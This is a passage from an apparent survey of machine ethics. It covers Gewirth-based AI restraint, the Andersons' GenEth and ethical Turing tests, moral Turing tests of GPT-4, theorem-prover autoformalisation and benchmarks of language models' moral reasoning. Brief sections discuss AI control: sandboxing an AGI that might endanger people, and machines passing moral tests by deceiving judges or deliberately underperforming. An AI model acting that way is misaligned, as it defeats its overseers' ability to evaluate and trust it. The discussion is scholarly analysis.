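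These results do not refute Gewirth. If "good for the burglar" only describes what the burglar wants, the "ought" has to come from an extra premise, as it does in the formal proof. If the phrase already expresses a normative judgement, Hume's Law does not apply, but Gewirth still has to explain how one person's judgement binds someone else.

### Using the principle to restrain an AI

Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposed using Gewirth's principle to stop an artificial general intelligence from threatening human survival. He wanted harmful behaviour to be as impossible for the system as squaring the circle with ruler and compass. He estimated that safety would require at most one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. The best physical measurements are accurate to only about twelve digits, and he estimated that at least one mathematics or physics paper in a million contains a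 serious mistake. He therefore called for a formal proof of Gewirth's argument that a computer could check.

Even a perfect proof would restrain an AI only under further assumptions, most of which Kornai discusses. The AI must have purposes and be able to follow the argument. It must think of itself as a single "I", which a loose coalition of programs might not do. It must also recognise humans as agents. In the formalisation, this follows from the premise that agents are agents in every context, but a real machine would have to identify agents from what it perceives.

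The AI must also be unwilling to live with a contradiction. Kornai notes that people do so all the time, as when they eat cheesecake they know they shouldn't. He speculates that a further theorem might show that AIs accepting the principle have an evolutionary advantage and could restrain the rest, but he does not prove one.

The comparison with squaring the circle is misleading in any case. Squaring the circle is impossible whatever an AI believes, but an AI that rejects Gewirth's principle, or accepts it and ignores it, can still kill people. Gewirth's argument shows at most that such an AI is inconsistent.

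Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, credit Fuenmayor and Benzmüller with the formal proof that Kornai had called for, and argue that an AI able to carry it out might behave safely "out of logical necessity". They admit much of their proposal is still a research plan. To experiment safely, they would confine AI systems to a sandbox where they can only prove theorems. They also leave open whether an AI's reasoning should control its drives or the other way round, and the proposal depends on the answer. An AI governed by the published premises would be dangerous even if its reasoning were in full control, because it could prove that everyone ought to lose their freedom.

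## A principle learned from ethicists and tested against ethicists

Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from what it is to act. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, instead ask ethicists what a machine should do in particular cases. A program then searches for a rule that fits the answers.

The Andersons' early program Jeremy was utilitarian. According to *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, it chose the action with the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected. The Andersons gave up utilitarianism because it can justify sacrificing one person for the good of many, and turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties. Ross had no formula for resolving conflicts between these duties and relied on the convictions of thoughtful, educated people. The Andersons hoped that a program could extract a formula from those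 convictions.

In 2006, Anderson, Anderson and Armen tested the idea with MedEthEx, a program for health workers whose patients refuse treatment. Verdicts on four of the 18 possible combinations of its three duties were enough for the program to find a rule that covered the rest. Under the rule, the worker should challenge a refusal if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or forfeit a large benefit. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) extended the method to other kinds of dilemma, and *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) applied it to a simulated robot and a real one.

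### Duties as numbers

GenEth, the program that gives the 2014 paper its name, describes a dilemma in four steps:

1. A feature is anything about an action that matters morally, such as harm or respect for autonomy. A whole number records how far the feature is present or absent.
2. Each feature brings a duty to maximise or minimise it. A positive number means that the action satisfies the duty, and a negative number means that it violates it.
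3. An action is a list of these numbers.
4. A case compares two actions by subtracting the worse action's numbers from the better action's.

The rule that GenEth learns, which the Andersons call a principle, consists of one or more clauses. With Δd for the difference between two actions on a duty and v for a minimum, each clause has this form:

Δd₁ ≥ v₁ ∧ Δd₂ ≥ v₂ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ

One action is preferable to another if the differences meet every minimum in at least one clause.

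GenEth finds the clauses by inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that looks for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. The positive examples are the ethicists' comparisons, and the negative examples are those comparisons reversed. The technique needs few examples and produces rules that people can read, which helps in ethics because agreed cases are scarce and people want reasons.

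### A patient who refuses a tablet

In one of the Andersons' cases, as Hooker and Kim present it, a system reminds a patient to take medicine that would make the patient slightly more comfortable, but the patient refuses it. The Andersons, following two biomedical ethicists, think the system should not notify the overseer. In a second, invented case, the patient will come to serious harm without the medicine, and the ethicists want the system to notify the overseer. The numbers below stand for preventing harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, in that order.

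| Case | Notify | Don't notify | Better minus worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight discomfort | (0, 1, −2) | (0, −1, 2) | (0, −2, 4) |
| Serious harm | (2, 1, −2) | (−2, −1, 2) | (4, 2, −4) |

GenEth starts with a principle so general that every action counts as preferable to every other, then raises the minimums until it excludes the reversed cases:

1. The first case requires the principle to accept (0, −2, 4) and reject (0, 2, −4). Raising the minimum for autonomy from −4 to −3 does this.
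2. The second case requires it to accept (4, 2, −4) and reject (−4, −2, 4). The existing clause gets both wrong. Raising its minimum for harm prevention to −3 excludes the reversed case.
3. The clause still doesn't cover notifying in the second case, so the program adds another, which requires only that the preferred action be at least 1 point better at preventing harm.

Under the resulting principle, one action is preferable to another if it prevents more harm, or if it is at most 3 points worse on each of harm and autonomy. The method guarantees that the principle gives the right answer in both cases.

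Now suppose a third patient will suffer moderate harm, so notifying scores (1, 1, −2) and not notifying scores (−1, −1, 2). Notifying is preferable by the clause about preventing more harm, but not notifying is also preferable because it is only 2 points worse on harm and respects autonomy. GenEth treats the two actions as equally good until an ethicist judges a case like this one.

A learned principle can rank a dangerous action as equal to a safer one. GenEth learned a principle with five clauses from six cases about when a car should take control from its driver. Under one clause, the action that keeps the car better in its lane is preferable, even if it endangers people. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to miss a pedestrian, and taking control would steer the car back towards the pedestrian. Taking control is preferable under the lane clause, but leaving the driver alone is preferable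 under the clause about harm. The principle therefore ranks the two as equal, although it fits all six training cases. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything a car might face, and they expect further cases to refine the principle.

The ties also interfere with ranking. The Andersons want machines to sort their possible actions from best to worst, which works only if preference is transitive. For example, three actions might differ only in their scores for lane-keeping and preventing harm, with X scoring (1, −2), Y (0, 1) and Z (1, 0). The driving principle makes X at least as good as Y because X keeps better to the lane, and Y at least as good as Z because Y prevents more harm. But X is worse than Z, which keeps to the lane equally well and is less dangerous. A program that sorted the list by comparing neighbours could leave X at the top.

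GenEth also checks the ethicists' verdicts for contradictions. If two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to withdraw a verdict or identify a difference, either a new feature or a finer scale for an old one. This makes ethicists explain their verdicts, but one who is determined to keep both can probably always find some difference. And when two ethicists disagree, the program can't decide between them. Schuster and Kilov (2025) point out in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that MedEthEx needed one definite verdict per case and so could only approximate the ethicist who trained it. The Andersons' answer is that machines shouldn't make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree.

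### The ethical Turing test

The Andersons evaluated the learned principles with what they call an ethical Turing test, comparing the principles' verdicts with those of ethicists. Five ethicists answered the same 28 questions about medicine reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and driving. They agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88 per cent. All five agreed with it on 17 questions, and a majority agreed on the other 11.

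The score is less impressive than it looks, because one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, or 85 per cent. GenEth had also learned from 17 of the 28 cases in the test. The system was bound to repeat its training verdicts on these, so the outsiders' answers show only whether they share those verdicts. The other 11 questions test whether GenEth generalised correctly, but the overall score combines both kinds of question. If all the outsiders' disagreements were on these new questions, they agreed with the system in only 27 of 44 answers, or 61 per cent.

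The Andersons think they could improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. But deciding which features matter is a large part of moral judgement, so whoever rewords the questions this way makes some of that judgement for the ethicists. Disagreement was greatest about patients who refuse treatment. The Andersons consider this less worrying because a machine is less likely to work in such a sensitive area, but they built MedEthEx for that area.

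They say that the test "verified" the principles. Software engineers would call it something closer to validation, because it compares the rule with moral judgements from outside the program. None of the proofs about Kant's or Gewirth's principles made such a comparison. Repeating the test with only new cases and only outside ethicists would provide much better evidence and cost little.

### Machines that pass for moral people

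In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a different comparison, the moral Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if judges can't distinguish its answers from a human's. The moral version restricts the conversation to morality. A machine could fail this test because its answers are noticeably better than a human's, so Allen and his colleagues suggested a comparative version, in which judges say which of two respondents is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

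Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that imitation is the wrong basis for judging a machine's morals. A machine could pass an imitation test by deceiving the judges or by giving acceptable answers for inadequate reasons. It could also pass while behaving worse than it is able to, since people set a low standard. Arnold and Scheutz proposed verification instead, by which they meant designing transparent and accountable reasoning that reliably indicates how the system will act.

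The objection about deception is strong against a test in which a machine writes essays for judges, but weaker against the Andersons' test, in which the ethicists only choose an action. GenEth also has much of the transparency that Arnold and Scheutz want, because a user can trace each clause to the cases behind it. But their alternative does not settle which reasoning a designer should make transparent. The hospital robots' proof was open to inspection, and a different ranking of outcomes would have produced an equally open proof for taking a patient's organs.

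Bohn (2024) argues in *The Moral Turing Test* that passing the behavioural test is sufficient for saying that a machine acts morally, though a machine might act morally and still fail. But passing shows that the machine resembles its judges' idea of a moral person, and that idea can be wrong. In a slave-owning society, a machine that defended slavery as fluently as people there did could have passed.

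### People rate a chatbot's moral answers

Language models have made these tests practical. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why some act was or wasn't wrong. The acts ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was among the best that 68 philosophy undergraduates had written.

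Without knowing that a machine was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages as more intelligent, fair, trustworthy and virtuous, and agreed with them more. Ratings for compassion did not differ significantly. The preference in agreement was moderate, averaging 2.1 on a scale from −10 (the human better in every pair) to +10 (GPT-4 better in every pair). That is equivalent to choosing GPT-4 in about six pairs out of ten if nobody abstains. When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written half the passages, 80 per cent of participants identified its work more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, as Allen and his colleagues had feared a superior machine might.

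A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the higher ratings to style. This is plausible because hardly anyone disputes that armed robbery is wrong, so raters were mostly comparing explanations. GPT-4's passages were also longer, averaging 405 characters against 324.

A study with harder questions and a more expert human for comparison found similar results. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Nine hundred people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. The Decoder reports that they found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but no more nuanced.

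Those raters were members of the public, who might miss a subtle mistake. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) therefore included academics and clergy among the 187 raters in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They used 20 of Appiah's columns published after the release of GPT-4, and gave the model one of his replies as a guide to style. Raters who saw Appiah's and GPT-4's answers without labels found GPT-4's more useful 57 per cent of the time. The experts chose GPT-4's 55.5 per cent of the time, but only 11 experts made this comparison, and the result is compatible with a clear preference among experts for either GPT-4 or Appiah.

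People's opinion of the author also affects their choice. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 people, those who saw only the dilemmas preferred to ask a human expert 72.6 per cent of the time. Those who read both answers chose the human's 53.2 per cent of the time when the authors were named and 46.3 per cent when they were not. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that people agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whether or not that belief was correct. Participants correctly identified the source 64 per cent of the time for an older OpenAI model and 71 per cent for a newer one, using clues such as typing errors and length. In the most troubling dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others, they agreed more with the newer model than with the humans. That model endorsed such sacrifices less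 often than the human respondents did, so participants may simply have preferred its verdict.

These experiments measure how good readers think the advice is. That matters if you want to know whether people will follow it, but advice that is persuasive and wrong would also score well. The Andersons' method has a tiny sample, but it avoids this problem because the ethicists choose an action without reading the machine's argument. Other researchers still use written arguments, but have experts write a rubric listing the points a good answer should cover.

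### The case against intuitions

Hooker and Kim object that the Andersons' method relies on people's moral intuitions, which conflict and can be swayed by morally irrelevant details of a situation. A system that learns from intuitions inherits these faults, even though one reason to build ethical machines is that people make mistakes. Keeping machines out of cases where ethicists disagree doesn't help, because a machine may have to act anyway, and doing nothing is also a choice.

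They add that professional ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than anyone else's. The evidence they cite is indirect because, as they admit in a footnote, it concerns whether ethicists live up to their own moral beliefs, and someone with good moral judgment can still behave badly.

Their alternative is to test an agent's reasons for consistency. Besides the test of generalisation, which asks whether the reasons would survive everyone acting on them, they propose two more:

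- **Joint autonomy:** an action must not interfere with other people's coherent plans. Two plans interfere only if the reasons for both can hold at once and one action prevents the other.
- **Utility:** among the actions that pass the other tests, the agent must be able to rationally believe that no alternative would do more good.

When a patient refuses a tablet, these tests favour notifying the overseer, which is the opposite of the ethicists' verdict. Notifying doesn't violate the patient's autonomy because it doesn't stop the patient from doing anything. The patient may not want the overseer to know, but that preference isn't a plan. Hooker and Kim also assume that notifying does more good, so their tests favour it over accepting the refusal.

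They then change the case so that the overseer withdraws a privilege, such as access to the garden. Notifying the overseer now blocks the plans of a patient who intends to refuse the tablet and use the garden anyway. But if the patient has given informed consent to the policy, a rational plan to use the garden must make an exception for when the patient has refused the tablet. The plan then never applies when the policy does, so the two cannot conflict. The consent must be genuine, meaning the patient understands the consequences and has a realistic alternative.

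Hooker and Kim also object to treating autonomy as a number. Suppose a company could benefit ten thousand shareholders by having an innocent manager sent to prison. If each shareholder gains one point, they argue, the violation of her autonomy has to count as −10,001 to prevent this, whereas with one shareholder −2 would be enough. This objection assumes that the system adds up its scores, but GenEth uses separate minimums, and the Andersons say they proved in 2006 that fixed weights can't capture how duties interact. The two-clause principle for the tablet would refuse to override a patient's autonomy for the sake of comfort alone, even if the comfort were worth ten thousand points.

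The example of the manager also shows how hard it is to do without intuitions. The example counts against the Andersons only because readers are sure that imprisoning her would be wrong. Hooker and Kim say that their method requires human judgement "only in matters of fact", but they leave "interference" undefined, and their decision that a preference doesn't count as a plan is a moral one. Someone who secretly reads a sleeping patient's diary doesn't interfere with any plan either. If reading the diary is wrong, one of the other tests has to rule it out, or the definition of autonomy is too narrow.

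Ross compared moral convictions to the observations on which a science depends. Scientists correct misleading observations with other observations rather than abandoning observation altogether. The Andersons add that long reflection on ethics brings expertise, and the philosopher Peter Singer has argued that people with the time and training to think about moral questions should reach sound conclusions more often. Schuster and Kilov reply that nobody can identify the real experts with confidence, because moral disagreements can't be settled by a test the way a biopsy can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about a mole.

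This weakens the comparison with science, but formal tests are no better off, because they have no equivalent of a biopsy either. Even Hooker and Kim give intuitions a role in reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. The two sides still give the reminder system opposite instructions about the patient who refuses a tablet, because they disagree about whether a patient is entitled to keep a harmless refusal private.

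## Language models that translate moral cases into logic

GenEth could learn from a case only after someone had scored it on every duty, and the designers of the earlier systems wrote their formulas by hand. Researchers now use language models to translate cases from ordinary English into formulas, a step called autoformalisation. A theorem prover then checks whether the verdict follows from the formulas.

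Combining a language model with a theorem prover is attractive because the model can translate almost any English text into the formulas a prover needs as input. Language models sometimes produce invalid arguments, so the prover handles the inference. It accepts only valid arguments, which guarantees that the verdict follows from the formulas, but nobody has proved that the formulas mean the same thing as the original English.

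### One patient in four logics

*Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, from January 2026, tests such a system on 103 cases, 47 of them from medical ethics and related fields. (NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one piece of text follows from another.) Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation that connects them. One of the cases goes roughly like this:

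- **Premises:** A patient with a high fever is severely confused and refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. You should respect other people's autonomy. It is good to promote their well-being.
- **Conclusion:** You ought to give the treatment.
- **Explanation:** The refusal would normally be a reason not to treat, and the benefit is a reason to treat. But the patient wasn't competent to refuse, so the refusal isn't an autonomous decision. Only the reason to treat remains.

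The system handles a case in four steps:

1. A language model translates the premises, explanation and conclusion into formulas and sketches a proof.
2. Isabelle/HOL checks that the formulas are well-formed and that the premises don't contradict one another.
3. Isabelle tries to prove the conclusion.
4. If the proof fails, the language model receives the step that failed and rewrites the explanation. The system allows up to three rewrites.

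The researchers can change the logic because they use LogiKEy to translate each logic into the same prover's language. They compared first-order logic (the ordinary logic of "all" and "some", which has no operator for obligation), SDL, Åqvist's system E, and Carmo and Jones's DDL.

For the feverish patient, OpenAI's GPT-4o failed at the first attempt in all four logics. It then added a different kind of sentence in each:

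| Logic | What GPT-4o's new sentence amounts to |
|---|---|
| First-order logic | The refusal is normally a reason not to treat, unless the patient lacks competence |
| SDL | If the benefit is the main consideration and the reason not to treat no longer counts, you ought to treat |
| System E | A refusal that isn't autonomous is no valid reason not to treat |
| DDL | If a refusal isn't autonomous, the duty to give life-saving treatment takes precedence |

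Only the DDL version ended in a proof. It represented the two competing reasons as conditional obligations, and the new sentence as another conditional obligation, to give the treatment if the patient isn't competent. Since the patient's confusion is one of the facts, an unconditional obligation to treat then follows in DDL. The versions in the other three logics represented "this is a reason to treat" as a statement with no logical connection to "ought".

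GPT-4o, not an ethicist, added this rule to fill a gap in the proof, and the rule also determines the answer to the moral question. It is plausible but needs exceptions, for example if the patient refused the same treatment a week earlier with a clear head.

The researchers fixed the verdict in advance, so changing the logic changed only whether the system found a proof and which premises it added. They say in a footnote that they study what explains a decision, whatever it is, and make no claim about how anyone should judge the cases. The same process could start from "You ought not to give the treatment". If the model then added the premise that even a confused refusal takes precedence, Isabelle would accept that proof too.

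These are the percentages of cases in which the system found a proof, as of January 2026:

| Logic | GPT-4o, all cases | DeepSeek, all cases | GPT-4o, ethics cases | DeepSeek, ethics cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 39.8 | 42.7 | 12.8 | 14.9 |
| SDL | 77.7 | 76.7 | 76.6 | 68.1 |
| System E | 51.5 | 60.2 | 38.3 | 53.2 |
| DDL | 74.8 | 61.2 | 83.0 | 66.0 |

First-order logic did best on the ten common-sense cases, but the deontic logics did much better than first-order logic on ethics. SDL came first overall, although it derives a contradiction from the story of the surgeon who doesn't operate. It did well partly because 24 of the cases concern relations such as the one between "must" and "may", and SDL has many of these relations built in.

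A high score therefore doesn't show that a logic is right. Every case comes with a conclusion that the system is supposed to prove, so a logic that proves too much has an advantage. DDL does prove too much, as Kjos-Hanssen showed, and the consistency check in step 2 can't detect this. A better test would include conclusions that don't follow and count how many the system proves.

### Must, may and "can choose to"

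In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (October 2025), Ozeki, Ando and colleagues tested how often five models, without a prover, could tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises. On 640 problems about obligation and permission, GPT-4o scored 84.2 per cent with no examples in the prompt and 97.0 per cent with one worked example of each type of inference. On 480 problems with two premises, such as "All teachers must be qualified; she need not be qualified; so she is not a teacher", it scored 78.3 per cent without examples and 92.3 per cent with them.

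GPT-4o's most surprising errors involved the simple inference that if you must do something, you may do it. Without examples, GPT-4o accepted this only 56.7 per cent of the time, yet it always accepted the equivalent inference that if you may not do something, it isn't true that you must. The wording often caused these errors. Some problems expressed permission as "you can choose to", which GPT-4o took to mean that the action is optional. It therefore denied that "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health".

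Many English speakers would agree with GPT-4o. If A stands for taking care of your health and P for "it is permitted that", the sentence could mean PA, or it could mean PA ∧ P¬A, meaning that you may do it but don't have to. In SDL, OA implies the first formula and contradicts the second.

The content of the sentences also affected the answers. GPT-4o got 94 per cent right when the sentences agreed with common sense and 72 per cent when they didn't, as with "It is not obligatory to care for your children". A prover doesn't have this bias, because it uses only the form of the sentences.

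But a prover running SDL would also lose marks on this test. The answer key marks Ross's inference, from "You must post the letter" to "You must post it or burn it", as invalid, although it is valid in SDL. It marks the inference from "You may travel to Japan or France" to "You may travel to Japan" as valid, although it is invalid in SDL. GPT-4o rejected Ross's inference in 40 per cent of problems when given no examples, and in all of them when the prompt included a single example of it. Philosophers still disagree about that inference, so whoever wrote the example determined which position GPT-4o's answers followed.

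### Tax, baggage and housing law

Legal rules allow a stricter test of translation than moral cases do, because a tax bill has a correct amount. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 questions about American federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The model receives the rules and the facts of a case, and either answers directly or translates both into Prolog, a programming language that derives answers from facts and rules. Because the questions supply the rules, they don't measure moral competence.

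The researchers evaluated eight general-purpose models on small sets of especially hard questions. These were the best results in April 2026:

| Hard questions | Best score with Prolog | Best direct score |
|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts (% correct) | 44.4 (o3) | 41.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| Baggage fees (% correct) | 90.8 (o3) | 37.8 (o3) |
| Tax, yes or no (macro-F1) | 52.7 (Kimi K2) | 70.0 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
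| Immigration appeals (macro-F1) | 65.9 (GPT-5.1) | 71.5 (GPT-5.1) |
| Housing law (macro-F1) | 46.8 (GPT-5.1) | 32.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

Macro-F1 is a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the two possible answers. AI companies have since released stronger models. The samples are also small, and with only 35 hard tax amounts, the margin of error around o3's 44.4 per cent runs from about 29 to 60 per cent.

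Prolog helped a lot with baggage fees, but only when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, o3's Prolog programs scored 18.5 per cent. All the baggage questions use the same airline rules, so a worked example probably gave the model much of the translation it needed. On the yes-or-no tax questions and the immigration appeals, the best direct answers scored higher than the best Prolog programs.

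Dou and colleagues also examined the questions that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong in every attempt with Prolog. In housing law, the models applied the wrong rule in more than 90 per cent of these failures. In calculating tax amounts, the most common error was encoding the wrong facts, such as whether someone files jointly with a spouse (42 to 52 per cent of failures, depending on the prompt), followed by applying the wrong rule (31 to 35 per cent). The failures on baggage fees were mostly arithmetic errors. Many of the faulty programs ran without an error message, because Prolog correctly derived the consequences of a bad translation. Of the four questions, a wrong rule concerns whether the formulas express the intended theory, and a wrong filing status concerns whether the input facts are correct.

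A language model also wrote the benchmark's reference program for each question, and the researchers kept a program if it ran and gave the known answer. This is a good check when the answer is a tax bill of several thousand dollars, which a wrong program would rarely match by chance. It is much weaker for a yes-or-no question, where a program with the wrong rule can easily give the right answer.

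In *DAR*, Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (June 2026) tried the hard questions on tax, baggage and immigration again without translating anything into logic. They put the rules in a file, which the model searched with ordinary text tools, and it could run calculations in Python. With the more effective of their two main set-ups, GPT-5.2's score on tax amounts rose from 30 to 60 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36 to 54. Four of the six open models, whose weights are public, got worse. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, fell from 34 to 11 per cent. Part of the problem for open models was speed, as about a quarter of their attempts in this set-up ran out of time. The best score on tax amounts in the paper's results, 77 per cent, came from an open model, Qwen3.5-397B, although Dou and colleagues conclude that such tools help frontier models and harm open ones.

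The scores in the two papers aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.1, answering directly, got 16 per cent of the tax amounts right in the April paper and 54 per cent in the June paper. Still, the June results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in finding the relevant rule, which a prover can't help with. But an answer reached by searching a file has no proof that anyone can check.

### Two translations, two verdicts

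Suppose a hospital's rulebook says: "Operate if the patient is in danger or wants surgery and a relative agrees, and otherwise do not operate." Let d stand for "the patient is in danger", w for "the patient wants surgery", r for "a relative agrees" and s for "the surgeon operates". The condition for operating has two possible structures:

- **Translation A:** (d ∨ w) ∧ r. A relative has to agree in every case.
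- **Translation B:** d ∨ (w ∧ r). A relative has to agree only if the patient isn't in danger.

An unconscious patient will die without surgery, and the hospital can't reach any relatives. So d is true, while w and r are false. The condition fails under translation A, and the prover derives O¬s, meaning that the surgeon ought not to operate. The condition holds under translation B, and the prover derives Os, meaning that the surgeon ought to. Both translations are grammatical and consistent, and both proofs are valid.

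Most readers would choose B because they can't believe that a hospital would let someone die for lack of a phone call. A language model that chose B would have made this moral judgement during translation, before the prover received anything. For another rule, the kinder reading might not be what its authors meant.

A prompt can also influence the translation. *Consistency Is Not Validity*, from October 2026, has a language model extract moral dilemmas from a text and encode the two duties in each as constraints for Z3, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. The prompt, which is printed in the paper, instructs the model to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible and suggests writing one as X and the other as not-X. If a doctor had bad news for a frightened patient, a model that followed these instructions could write honesty as "tell the patient"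 and compassion as "don't tell the patient", and Z3 would confirm that the duties conflict. But the doctor could satisfy both duties by breaking the news gently, or by waiting an hour until the patient's daughter arrives, so the conflict would have come from the translation.

The same problem affects attempts to find contradictions in language models' answers. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates the answers models give to moral dilemmas into modal logic, the family that includes SDL, and looks for conflicts between them. In a dilemma about honesty towards a mother with late-stage dementia, one answer was that the right choice depends on motivations and consequences, and another was that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect her. These answers may well conflict if "depends on" means "depends only on", but they are compatible if it means "depends partly on".

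### The falling cost of proof

The translation remains unproved, but proofs about programs now take far less human work. They used to take experts years, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. These proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Claude also wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, working largely by itself, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

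Language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do no harm. If a model produces nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again (Kleppmann 2025, *Prediction*). No comparable program can reject a bad translation of a moral rule, because it would need a formal statement of what the rule means, and the translation was supposed to provide that statement.

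The first of the four questions, whether the program follows the formulas, has therefore become much easier to answer for ordinary code. The hospital robots' designers assumed that a robot does what it ought to do, and engineers could now try to prove this about a real control program. Bremner and colleagues gave up an exhaustive search of three tasks after a week, but a general proof might cover any number of tasks at once. Jilk warns that developers must repeat the proof whenever they change the code, though this matters less if a language model can redo it. This progress does not extend to the language model that does the translating, because nobody has a specification that lists the correct formulas for every English sentence.

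Making proofs easier to produce helps somewhat with the second question, whether the formulas express the intended theory. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes specification, modelling and choosing assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. But a language model could run many of the checks that people tend to skip, such as deleting each assumption in turn, which would have exposed the fault in Singh's proof about lying. Several models could also translate the same rule independently, and a prover could test whether their formulas are equivalent. In the hospital example, a disagreement would alert the managers to the ambiguity. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the translation is right, because models trained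 on similar text may make the same mistake.

The answer to the fourth question, about the facts, still depends on whoever records that the patient is confused. Easier proofs also don't answer the third question, whether the theory is right. A hospital could now verify its robots against J*, the code under which they take a patient's organs, as easily as against O*, which protects the patient.

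## Testing the moral reasoning of language models without a formal logic

Language models give most of their moral advice without using a theorem prover. A model generates its answer from billions of numbers that its developers set by training, and these numbers contain no readable list of duties. Because the model has no formulas, researchers cannot check whether it follows them or whether they express the intended theory. They can only study what the model writes and does, and how that changes when they change the case.

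### Performance and competence

Readers in the moral Turing tests often preferred a model's advice to a human's. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that results like these measure moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate answers. Moral competence is the ability to produce those answers on the basis of morally relevant considerations. For example, two trainee nurses might both refuse to give a patient a second dose of paracetamol after two hours, one because she knows that too much paracetamol damages the liver, and the other because he refuses every request made in the morning. They perform equally well on this request, but their answers would differ if a patient asked for an early second dose in the afternoon, when the second nurse's rule no longer applies.

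The distinction matters because nobody can test every case, and a run of good answers is weak evidence about the next answer unless something stable produces them all. Haas and colleagues think competence is likely to be the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, for instance if hospitals used it to help allocate organs. Bringsjord had a similar worry about robots.

UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university, describes three obstacles to testing for competence. One is imitation, because models have in effect memorised the standard moral tests and experts' commentary on them, so they can reproduce a good answer without working it out. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) reports some evidence of this. Models' scores fall substantially when researchers change the language or the prompt for a questionnaire that psychologists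 use to measure how principled someone's moral reasoning is. Haas and colleagues recommend unfamiliar cases that a model can't answer well by merely guessing what people want to hear. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and unusual family relationships.

Another obstacle is that moral considerations interact. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie is part of planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Haas and colleagues therefore propose varying the details of each case to check that a model's verdict changes with morally relevant details, such as the party, and not with irrelevant ones, such as the day. They would also vary the format, because in one study models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they chose from a list or answered briefly in their own words.

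The remaining obstacle is that values differ between cultures and areas of life, a problem that better test questions cannot solve. Haas and colleagues suggest a global initiative to write tests for particular cultures. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real-life dilemmas and found that the models matched people's judgements where most people agreed. Where people were divided, the models did not reflect the range of views and relied on a narrower set of values. Whether a model should reflect that range depends on its job. Doing so would help an ethics committee that wants to hear every side, but a bedside robot has to decide whether to give a treatment.

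### Noticing what matters

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethics of language models. The vast majority used cases that point out the morally relevant facts. A typical case might state in one line that a feverish patient is confused and refuses treatment. In a real hospital, the confusion might appear once in twelve pages of mostly routine notes. Snoswell and colleagues call the ability to pick out such a fact moral sensitivity, and few studies test it. They also object that most studies grade verdicts against an answer key, although reasonable people disagree about many of the answers.

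In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested the moral sensitivity of six models. They compared the models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on five skills: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, connecting them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and recognising when information is missing. On standard cases, the models generally did better than the ordinary people on several of these skills. The researchers then wrote new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at identifying those features.

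This result concerns a task that people did for every earlier system. They labelled the empty field for the aircraft, scored the duties for GenEth and decided whether a Kantian maxim should mention the hospital next to the weapons factory. A language model that reads raw notes has to do this task itself, and standard test cases don't show whether it can.

### Grading an answer by its reasoning

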